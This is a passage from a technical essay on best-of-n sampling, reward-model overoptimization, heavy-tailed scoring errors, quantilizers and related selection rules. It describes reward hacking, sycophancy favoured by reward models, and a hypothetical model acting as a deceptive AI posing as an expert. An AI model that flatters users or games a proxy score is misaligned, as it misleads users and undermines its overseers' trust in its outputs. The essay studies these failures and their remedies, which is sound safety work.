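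- In a group of five tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in simulation, safe completion fell from 82 per cent at n = 30 to 70 per cent at n = 75.

Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, because the examples showed the effect. With 60 cases, six values of n and only ten episodes per case, some large reversals would turn up by chance. When the researchers repeated the human-hands group with 18 runs per task, safe completion again fell, from 77 to 64 per cent. A similar reversal in a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks weakened with more runs. The examples therefore show that selection can worsen results on particular tasks, but not how often it does.

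In a separate analysis of 40 of the cases, the researchers counted decisions in which the selected movement broke a constraint although the verifier had predicted no violation. With noisy positions, they replayed saved decisions and considered only candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe. The count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With the other two errors, it rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Rejecting every movement with a predicted violation would not have caught any of these. Overall violations could still fall, because a larger set of candidates also offers more ways to avoid the dangers that the verifier does predict.

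Soft selection recovered some of the loss. It draws one of the 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn, instead of always taking the top one. The researchers tried four settings for how strongly the draw favours high scores, and the table gives the best one they report for each error.

| Error in the verifier's simulation | Best-of-75: safe completion | Best-of-75: violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
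|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Reporting the best of four settings makes soft selection look somewhat better than it would in use, where nobody knows the verifier's error in advance. Very soft selection lost most of the gain. Two results in the table exceed the 49.8 per cent that strict selection reached with an error-free verifier. These differences are close to what chance would produce, but they could be real, because even the error-free verifier looks only five control steps ahead, so its score is also a proxy for finishing the task safely.

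### Selecting for flattery

The kind of answer selected can also change without this showing in average quality. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is mistaken. People may prefer sycophantic answers when they compare responses, and a reward model trained on their choices could then learn to score such answers highly.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first looked for a preference for sycophancy in people's choices between pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected those choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to favour truthful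 answers.

Sharma and colleagues ran best-of-n against the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. As n grew, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because sycophancy is only one of several traits the reward model rewards, so an answer can score highest for other reasons.

The researchers also tested a second scorer, which used the same reward model but put a conversation in front of each answer in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n gave more truthful answers with this scorer than with the original. The original scorer had evidently ranked more truthful drafts below others. In this case a developer could get better answers without changing the policy or drawing more drafts.

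That experiment dates from 2023, and later work has refined the explanation based on people's preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons with a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between collections. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. The study concludes that preference data can contain local pressure to agree, which depends on the validity of the claim, the user's openness, the subject and the annotators' instructions.

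The study did not test best-of-n, but its findings suggest how to test it. If a reward model has learned to favour agreement only in certain situations, selection will increase flattery in those situations and may reduce it elsewhere. An average over all requests could then stay flat while answers to mistaken users get worse. The test would therefore need separate curves against n for users who are right and users who are wrong.

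## Which scoring errors make more samples harmful

Every scorer makes errors, and selection favours outputs that the scorer overrates. In the simplest model of an imperfect scorer, the selected output's quality still rises without limit as n grows, so this bias alone doesn't make larger n harmful.

### Noise that disappoints but does no harm

Suppose the true value of drafts follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each draft's score is its true value plus independent normal noise of the same size. Half of the variation in scores is then noise, so on average half of a draft's lead over the mean score is luck. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts scores 3.2 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, above the mean, but its true value is only 2.3 points above the mean.

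Anyone who took the score at face value would get half of what they expected. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The true value still rises with more drafts, from 1.25 with sixteen to 2.3 with 1,000 and about 3.0 with 60,000. A perfect scorer would have reached 3.2 with 1,000 drafts, so the noise removes about 29 per cent of the gain, and this share is the same at every n. The gap between score and true value is as large as the true value itself, so it also widens as n grows. Overoptimization requires the true value to fall, so a widening gap is not evidence of it.

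This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. In the extremal variant, the scorer fails on unfamiliar outputs, so average true value may rise with the score up to a point and then fall. Regressional errors are not always harmless either, because some kinds of pure noise can wipe out everything that selection gained.

### Why the top of the ranking decides

Gui and colleagues give a general way to tell when more drafts can hurt. Rank all the outputs a policy might produce for a request by score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of the outputs at score quantile u. The winner of best-of-n lands at quantile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average true value is

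V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

This is a weighted average of the curve Q, and the weight moves towards the top scores as n grows.

One more draft changes the result only if it beats the best so far. The gain or loss is the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The change crosses a given quantile u only if all n existing drafts lie below u and the new draft lies above it, which has probability u^n(1 − u). This probability is largest at u = n/(n+1). The effect of a seventeenth draft therefore depends mostly on how Q changes near the 94th percentile, and that of a 1,001st on how it changes near the 99.9th.

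If Q never falls, an extra draft never lowers the average quality, V(n). If Q rises to a peak and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak, so once an extra draft stops helping, no later draft will help. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q does. It may change direction less often, because averaging can smooth out a small dip in Q. For very large n, V(n) approaches the height of Q at its right-hand end, so it depends on how good the highest-scoring outputs are.

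### Three kinds of error tail

The right-hand end of Q depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues work this out for a true value that has a fixed maximum and errors that are independent of it. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good (true value 1) and half are worthless (true value 0). A score of 4 could come from a good output with an error of 3 or a worthless one with an error of 4. The table gives the chance that an output with a given score is good, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

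| Distribution of errors | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 71% | 60% | 51% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last. An error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good output. Best-of-n therefore keeps improving towards the maximum true value. With Laplace errors, the factor stays the same, here about 2.7. Above a certain score, higher-scoring outputs are no more likely to be good, so best-of-n levels off at 73 per cent good outputs.

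Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the output's quality. As the number of drafts, n, grows, the share of good outputs rises and then falls back towards 50 per cent, the policy's share without selection. In this example the share peaks at 11 drafts, even when the scale of the noise is tripled.

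The fall can be extremely slow. The remaining gain eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, and fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. With 3 degrees of freedom, n has to grow eightfold to halve the remaining gain. With 30, where the distribution is close to normal, n has to grow about a billionfold. The gain approaches the same limit in both cases, but only in the first would it fall fast enough to matter to anyone running a product.

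Simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 drafts are consistent with this. Errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a clear decline in true value at all six levels of scorer accuracy tested, while errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced none. A more accurate scorer delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 drafts to 32 and cut the loss between the peak and 512 drafts from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

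Two details make the heavy-tailed case less alarming. As the number of samples grows, quality returns to the policy's average but doesn't settle below it, so the developer wastes computation but does no worse than with a single draft. The return to average also depends on the true value having a maximum. If a few emails sold a thousand times more boots than the rest, and such successes were about as common as equally large prediction errors, a very high score would often mark a real success and selection would keep helping.

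A scorer's errors can have heavy tails even if nearly all of them are normally distributed. If a tiny fraction come from a heavy-tailed distribution, those few errors account for nearly all of the most extreme scores, and the quality of the selected response still eventually returns to the average as the number of samples grows. A smaller fraction delays this decline but doesn't prevent it.

### Heavy tails and KL penalties

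Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, penalizing the policy for its KL divergence from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examined how a policy can escape this penalty.

Suppose the scorer's errors have a power-law tail, so that the original policy produces an output scoring above one million with probability 10^(−18). A new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average score rises by at least 1,000 or so, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.03 nats. Its true value hardly changes, because 99.9 per cent of its outputs come from the original distribution and the rest score highly through error. A policy that produced still higher-scoring outputs less often could have a higher average score and a smaller divergence.

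If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 500 million nats, because a score of one million would be so improbable under the original policy. A KL penalty would rule it out. How well the penalty works therefore depends on the same property of the errors that determines whether best-of-n keeps improving.

Best-of-n is much less prone to this failure. It can return an output at most n times as often as the policy would, so even a million drafts would almost never include an output with a probability of 10^(−18). Training could make such an output common, but only if one came up during training and was reinforced.

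### When bad outputs get the largest errors

So far we have assumed that scoring errors are independent of an output's true value. Gui and colleagues show that without this assumption, selection can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. If the spread of the errors varies with true value, the most extreme scores come from the outputs with the widest spread, however bad those outputs are.

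In their simulations, quality kept rising up to 512 drafts in all six cases when the scorer's errors were larger for better outputs. When errors were larger for worse outputs, quality fell in four of six cases, after peaking at 4, 6, 12 and 32 drafts. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations of true value. Since no output could be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the average, the selected outputs were by then worse, on average, than randomly chosen ones. In one of those four cases, the scorer still ranked the better of two outputs higher 83 per cent of the time.

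*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same danger for questions with right and wrong answers. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, then n drafts contain about np correct answers and n(1−p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. With more drafts, both maxima move into the upper tails of their distributions, and the outcome depends on which tail extends to higher scores.

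If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed, then for large enough n the top-scoring sample almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the two means are. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers' scores vary more. As n grows, accuracy first rises because of the difference in means, then falls towards zero, far below the policy's own accuracy p, because of the difference in spreads.

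The highest of n normal scores lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the correct and incorrect maxima equal gives the approximate number of drafts at which the incorrect answers catch up:

n\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Here μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2, they catch up at about 7 drafts. If it is 1.5, they catch up at about 3,000 drafts, and if it is 1.25, at about 80 trillion. The formula is only a rough guide, especially at small n, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can determine whether the decline occurs within a practical number of drafts.

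### Four possible curves

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four ways true value can change as selection gets stronger. These match the four cases that Yano and colleagues derive from the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Going from one draft to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. The effect of drawing many drafts depends on the tails of the two score distributions.

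| As n grows, quality typically | Name of the pattern | A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | Answers that take the top scores in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises throughout | monotonic improvement | yes | correct |
| rises, then falls | reward hacking | yes | incorrect |
| falls, then rises | reward grokking | no | correct |
| falls throughout | immediate decline | no | incorrect |

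The names come from a paper whose main theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and covers selection methods with a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, where a higher setting consistently moves probability towards higher-scoring outputs. Under these conditions, as the setting increases, the average true reward either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once. Two of the four patterns end in improvement, so the theorem doesn't show that a decline is inevitable, despite its title.

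The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of the shop's emails are worth 0, the next 40 per cent are worth 1, the next 9.9 per cent are worth 0.2, and the top 0.1 per cent are worth 0.7. The winner's average value is 0.42 with one draft, 0.66 with 4, 0.23 with 50 and 0.70 with 10,000. This average rises, falls and rises again, although the example meets every condition of the theorem. This is consistent with the result by Gui and colleagues, because Q changes direction twice.

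Such curves could well occur in practice. Gui and colleagues point out that an average over easy and hard requests can turn several times, even if the curve for each request has only one peak. This matters for HedgeTune, their method for choosing how hard to select, because it relies on a single turning point.

### What real scorers do

To find out how common harmful tails are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of question from a public collection: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. This made 65 pairs of reward model and task. Four language models from 2024 had written 32 answers to each question, and the collection records which are correct.

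In six pairs, all in Python programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers contained a smaller share of correct ones than the whole pool did. The table gives the number of drafts at which each reward model did best, how much accuracy it had lost by n = 32, and, in the last column, how often it ranks a correct program above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (percentage points) | Correct program ranked higher |
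|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 | 54% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 | 51% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 | 46% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 | 48% |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 | 39% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 | 45% |

Only Eurus-7B passed a strict statistical test for performance that rises and then falls as n grows. Four of the other scorers did best with a single unselected answer, and all four rank correct programs above incorrect ones less than half the time. That poor ranking explains why selection backfired for them, without a theory of tails. Across the 65 pairs, ordinary ranking accuracy and a measurement of the top scores were about equally good at predicting where a limit on n would help.

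The high-scoring incorrect programs looked more polished than other incorrect ones. They were about 13 per cent longer, and more of them were valid Python and included a description of what the function does. The loss of accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B as the scorer, accuracy fell by 17.8 points from its peak on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, but by only 1.1 points on programs by Llama 3 8B. A scorer that is safe to use with one policy may therefore be unsafe with another.

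The other 59 pairs are reassuring only up to n = 32, the size of the pools. A second experiment took 256 answers from one model to each of 1,819 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. With the question and answer presented normally, none produced a statistically clear decline.

One clear decline appeared when Gui and colleagues gave a reward model called Tulu the answers without the questions, formatted as if a user had written them. On the harder set of problems, its best n fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell 6 points between 4 and 256 drafts. When they restored the usual format but replaced the question with a placeholder, the clear decline disappeared. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to have mattered more than the missing question, as one would expect from extremal Goodhart.

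Yano and colleagues used much larger pools, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming, and scored them with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89 per cent of cases, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance. Under the normal model, that combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. In the experiments, accuracy sometimes kept improving slowly, sometimes levelled off and sometimes declined. A larger variance among incorrect answers is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that accuracy will fall at any practical n, because variance describes the whole distribution and best-of-n depends on the highest scores.

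### What "always backfires" would require

Given enough drafts, best-of-n returns the highest-scoring output that the policy can produce. Enough selection would therefore always backfire only if, for every request, that output were worse than what a smaller n would have found on average. Selection does not guarantee this. Normal noise and Laplace noise are both counterexamples, although Laplace noise does stop more drafts from helping.

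Quality falls from its peak only if errors dominate the highest scores. Heavy-tailed errors can do this when quality has an upper limit, even if the errors are independent of quality. Selection ends up worse than a single draft only if the errors are also related to quality, so that bad outputs are over-represented at the very top. The curve Gao and colleagues fitted to their measurements would eventually fall below its starting point if extended. Independent errors of the kinds considered here wouldn't produce that in the long run, so if the extrapolation is right, the proxies' errors depended on how good the answers were.

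The claim also holds only when n is large enough for the bad outputs to appear among the samples. At small n, a scoring flaw confined to the rarest outputs barely changes the average result. A shop could ignore that effect in its boot emails, but even a small effect may be unacceptable if the worst outcome is catastrophic.

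## Selection rules that stop short of the top score

If a scorer makes its worst errors among the outputs it scores highest, a developer can keep the scorer but stop selecting the top output, which makes the selection step itself moderate. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, with different guarantees.

### Quantilizers

The best-known rule of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2015. It ranks the policy's outputs by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.05, the shop would send a random email from the top 5 per cent of those the model might write. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over everything the policy can produce.

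The top slice has total probability q, so drawing from it makes each output inside it 1/q times as likely and rules out all the others. Let p(y) be the policy's probability of output y and h(y) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ (over the top slice) p(y)·h(y)/q ≤ (1/q) × Σ (over all outputs) p(y)·h(y)

The right-hand side is larger only because it also counts the harm of outputs outside the slice. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the policy's. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, which does at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which does at most 100 times as much.

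The bound can fail if harm can be negative. Suppose half the shop's drafts bring a hidden benefit of £10 and the other half a hidden loss of £10. The policy's average hidden harm is zero, so the bound, which is 1/q times that average, is also zero. But if the click predictor scores the losing half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses £10 every time.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all rules that make no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection, because it raises the probability of the best outputs by the full factor of 1/q and never picks the rest. Best-of-n stays within the same limit when q = 1/n, so its expected score can't exceed that quantilizer's. If scores are normally distributed, a random draw from the top 5 per cent averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for best-of-20.

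Best-of-20 is roughly a 5 per cent quantilizer without a sharp cutoff. About 64 per cent of its winners come from the top 5 per cent and the rest from lower down. Both rules limit the expected cost of the deceptive email to £10, compared with 50p for an unselected draft.

The two rules give different results when the shop draws more than 20 drafts. To approximate the 5 per cent quantilizer, the shop can draw N drafts and pick at random from the top N/20. With 20 drafts, this is the same as best-of-20. With 1,000, the shop picks from the top 50 and still sends the deceptive email at most 2 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 sends it up to 63 per cent of the time. Under the quantilizer, extra drafts make the top 5 per cent easier to identify, but the shop still picks at random from that same fraction.

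Quantilizing also partly addresses the worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. Handing a task to a maximizer can be an effective way to satisfice, but MIRI points out that it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize, because a sensible base distribution would seldom include that action. This argument depends on the choice of base distribution. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

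### A bar instead of a ranking

The shop could skip the ranking and send the first draft whose predicted click rate meets a threshold. If a fraction q of the policy's outputs meet it, the draft the shop sends has exactly the same distribution as the output of a quantilizer with that q, and finding it takes 1/q drafts on average. A satisficer that looks at drafts in random order is therefore a quantilizer whose q depends on the threshold.

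In the earlier example, 300 drafts in 1,000 clear the bar of 5 per cent, so no email becomes more than 3.3 times as likely. If only one draft in 100 clears the bar, an email can become up to 100 times as likely, the same limit as for best-of-100, and the shop needs about 100 drafts to find one that clears it.

A fixed bar can also be far more selective than intended, because q changes from one request to the next. Suppose the shop keeps its 5 per cent bar for an email about new delivery terms, and no honest draft reaches it. The program keeps drawing until it gets "Problem with your order", after about 1,000 drafts, and sends that email every time. Best-of-20 would send it only 2 per cent of the time. Setting the bar at a percentile of the scores for each request would keep q fixed and avoid this problem.

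Limiting the number of drafts would also help. With at most n drafts, no output can become more than n times as likely as in a single draw, even if the bar is out of reach, provided the shop sends nothing or an arbitrary draft when all n fail. Capping n is also the simplest remedy for best-of-n itself, since it adds no computation and needs no new algorithm. Its weakness is that n sets both the safety limit and the computing budget, so a developer who raises n when computation gets cheaper also loosens the limit.

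### Softer draws

Soft best-of-n recovered some of the robots' losses in the experiments with a faulty simulator. It draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 each of the n outputs has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output can have more than e^λ times the weight of another, so no output can become more than e^λ times as likely as under the policy, however large n is. At λ = 3 that limit is about 20.

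*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested this on 60,000 responses to a single request. The proxy score matched the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where the researchers reversed it. When the reversal covered the top 5 per cent, soft selection with the best λ earned about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n once there were about 50 drafts or more. In a second test, with small reward models trained on another reward model's preferences, a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that followed. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best λ was 0, which means no selection.

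As the number of drafts grows, soft best-of-n approaches the reward-tilted distribution, the exponential reweighting that is also the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Sampling from this distribution exactly is hard, because making the new probabilities sum to one requires adding up the weights of every text the model could write. Rejection sampling avoids this sum by discarding most outputs at random so that the survivors follow the desired distribution. Huang and colleagues point out that the number of drafts it needs grows exponentially with λ. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, it needs on the order of 22,000. QAlign, a method from 2025, instead revises one answer repeatedly, accepting or rejecting each revision by a random rule that depends on the scores, and its answers gradually come to follow the tilted distribution.

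A selection rule can reach the tilted distribution and still be unsafe. If scores have no upper limit, the exponential can multiply an output's probability by any amount, so heavy-tailed errors in the scores are as dangerous here as in training with a KL penalty.

Best-of-Poisson comes close to the tilted distribution with much less work. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more draft than that number, and returns the best draft. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. Its density at score quantile u is (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)), which peaks at μ + 1. It can therefore multiply an output's probability by at most the average number of drafts, as with best-of-n. In the experiments, the true reward fell in the same way when μ was too high.

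All of these methods need someone to choose a setting, which HedgeTune can do. It takes a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true value, which might come from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It then finds the setting at which the average true value stops rising. For best-of-n, where r(u) is the true value at quantile u, it solves

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive only above the quantile e^(−1/n), which is about the 95th percentile for n = 20. At the solution, the gain above that point from slightly increasing n equals the loss below it. A calibration sample of 1,000 emails has about 50 above the 95th percentile and, on average, one deceptive email. That may be enough to estimate average quality, but it gives very little information about the harm from a rare disaster.

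### Distrusting unfamiliar outputs

Other remedies still take the top-scoring answer but try to correct the score. The earlier approach was to train several reward models and use their lowest score, or to deduct points where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) supports this approach, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking. Disagreement reveals an error only if the models don't all make it, so an ensemble will miss a shared tendency to overrate long answers.

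Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for unfamiliar answers more directly. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they use it to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. At selection, they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward, a penalty they call "caution", and return the answer with the highest result.

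The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy with 512 drafts on three sets of problems. The network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
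| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. More surprisingly, on the two sets the network had never seen, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring this reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward (middle column).

Part of the gain may come from penalizing answers in the wrong format, which a short program could also do. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it did not follow the required format. The network does seem to detect more than general unfamiliarity, though. A version trained to reproduce a random network's features reached at most 74.9 per cent on GSM8K with 512 drafts, against 81.0 per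 cent for the best setting of the original.

Caution has no guarantee like the quantilizer's. It still picks the highest-scoring draft, though it uses a better score, and with enough drafts it could pick an answer that the reward model overrates and the network rates as familiar.

### Is best-of-n already optimal?

Huang and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Sriraman and Block about whether selection rules need to stop short of the top score, mostly because the two papers measure different things. Adam Block is an author of both.

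Huang and colleagues measure success by comparing the average true value of the selected outputs with that of outputs from a better policy that the developer would like to match. Two quantities limit how close any method can get: ε, the scorer's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary outputs, and the coverage coefficient C. C is the average, over the better policy's outputs, of how many times likelier each output is under that policy than under the real one. If C is large, good outputs are rare in the real policy, and selection has to favor high scores strongly to find them.

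In the worst case, every method provably falls short by at least a quarter of √C × ε. Best-of-n can do worse than that even with the ideal n, with a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046. Best-of-n has this problem because a developer needs a large n to find good outputs but a small n to avoid the scorer's errors.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses a separate parameter for each job. It multiplies an output's probability by (score − cutoff)/β if the score is above the cutoff, and by zero otherwise. The program estimates the cutoff from a batch of drafts so that the new probabilities sum to one, then draws an output by rejection sampling. Outputs further above the cutoff get a larger multiplier, whereas a quantilizer uses the same multiplier for everything above its cutoff. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β =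 0.005, the cutoff is 0.9 and the top output becomes 20 times as likely. More drafts make the sampling more accurate but don't raise that factor. The method's worst-case shortfall matches the √C × ε limit up to a constant factor.

The measured gains were modest. With a small language model (Phi-3-Mini) and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 per cent relative to the policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1 per cent against 12.4 for pessimism. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used the best β they found for it but did not tune n for best-of-n.

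Their theory predicts such small differences for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n matches the worst-case limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the limit is based on uniform coverage, which uses the largest factor for any single output instead of the average. When the better policy picks evenly among the correct answers, the two are equal.

Sriraman and Block replace both measures. They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the returned output is truly better than a fresh one from the policy, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it misjudges which of two ordinary outputs is better. This error measure suits reward models, which developers train on comparisons, and best-of-n, which uses scores only to rank outputs. Squared error, by contrast, depends on the scale of the scores. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen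 n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The two results are compatible because the worst cases for average value involve rare outputs whose true value differs enormously from their score, and such outputs hardly affect a win rate. A deceptive email counts as one lost comparison whether it costs the shop £500 or £5 million. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average value. The win rate may be the right measure for someone choosing between ordinary summaries, but it is the wrong one for someone worried about rare disasters, and Sriraman and Block's defence of best-of-n doesn't cover that case.

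Their guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. The part of the bound that covers scoring errors grows as n × e × log(1/e), where e is the pairwise error. If the unstated constant is 1, this part exceeds 1 at n = 22 for e = 1 per cent, and at n = 5 for e = 10 per cent. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then gives no information. Several of the reward models in the programming tests described earlier misjudged about half of all pairs. The error term in the bound by Huang and colleagues also grows with n, but more slowly, reaching 1 at n = 100 when ε = 0.1. Both papers are more useful for explaining why too many drafts can hurt than for choosing n.

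Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-n still overoptimizes when n is too large, and they propose a variant that does not. It draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top N/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although their paper does not cite Taylor's. They derive it as the policy with the best expected score under a penalty for making outputs more than M times as likely as the base policy does. They prove a guarantee on its win rate that does not worsen as N grows, and they prove that inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse by their measure. Since M still needs tuning, they expect most developers to stay with best-of-n.

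In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to decide case by case how boldly to select. They show that light-tailed rewards favour bold selection and that heavy-tailed rewards call for pessimism, so their method adjusts its penalty to the tail. They report better results than fixed strategies in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference evaluations. However, a heavy tail in the scores can come from real successes as well as from errors.

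### Does a quantilizer only trade capability for safety?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. This is true of the guaranteed limit on harm, which loosens as the average score rises. If scores are normally distributed, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score from 1.75 to 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and raises the limit from 10 to 100 times the base model's harm. Lowering q again to 0.001 adds 0.7 standard deviations and raises the limit to 1,000 times the base model's harm.

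This limit is an upper bound, and the actual harm depends on where the harmful outputs rank. If a fraction f of the policy's expected harm comes from outputs in the top slice, the quantilizer's expected harm is f/q times the policy's. When harm is spread evenly over the scores, f equals q and selection leaves expected harm unchanged. When harmful outputs mostly score badly, selection improves the system's outputs and also reduces expected harm.

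The boot emails can show both effects. Suppose that, besides the deceptive draft, one draft in 50 is garbled, scores near the bottom and costs the shop £100 in lost sales. A single unselected draft then has an expected cost of £2.50, of which £2 comes from garbled emails. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never sends a garbled email but sends the deceptive one twice as often, so the expected cost falls to £1. It rises back to £2.50 at q = 0.2 and to £5 at q = 0.1. Mild selection therefore improves both the average score and the expected cost, and the trade-off the post describes begins only once deceptive emails account for most of the cost.

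A developer could look for that point by checking how harmful outputs rank, but only for harms common enough to appear in a sample. The post warns of a rarer harm, in which the model plays a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. If that happened once in a million drafts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would raise it to at most once in 10,000, and nobody would have seen it in testing. One commenter considers this statistical trade-off fairly unimportant compared with the chance that the base distribution is already unsafe, which no choice of q can fix.

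The post's author also objects to the amount of computation required. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about 100 drafts for a gain that grows only with the logarithm of that number, and the author suspects that training a larger model for longer would be a better use of the computation. The same commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the developer runs the selection only once. The new model would become the policy, and selecting among its outputs would multiply probabilities that the first round had already raised.

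## Selecting repeatedly instead of once

If the developer selects only once, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy. This limit no longer holds if the developer selects after every step of an answer, shows the model its best earlier answers and asks for better ones, or trains the model on the selected answers. Each round then starts from what the previous round selected, and the system can reach outputs that nobody would find by sampling the original policy.

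### What lies outside a policy's support

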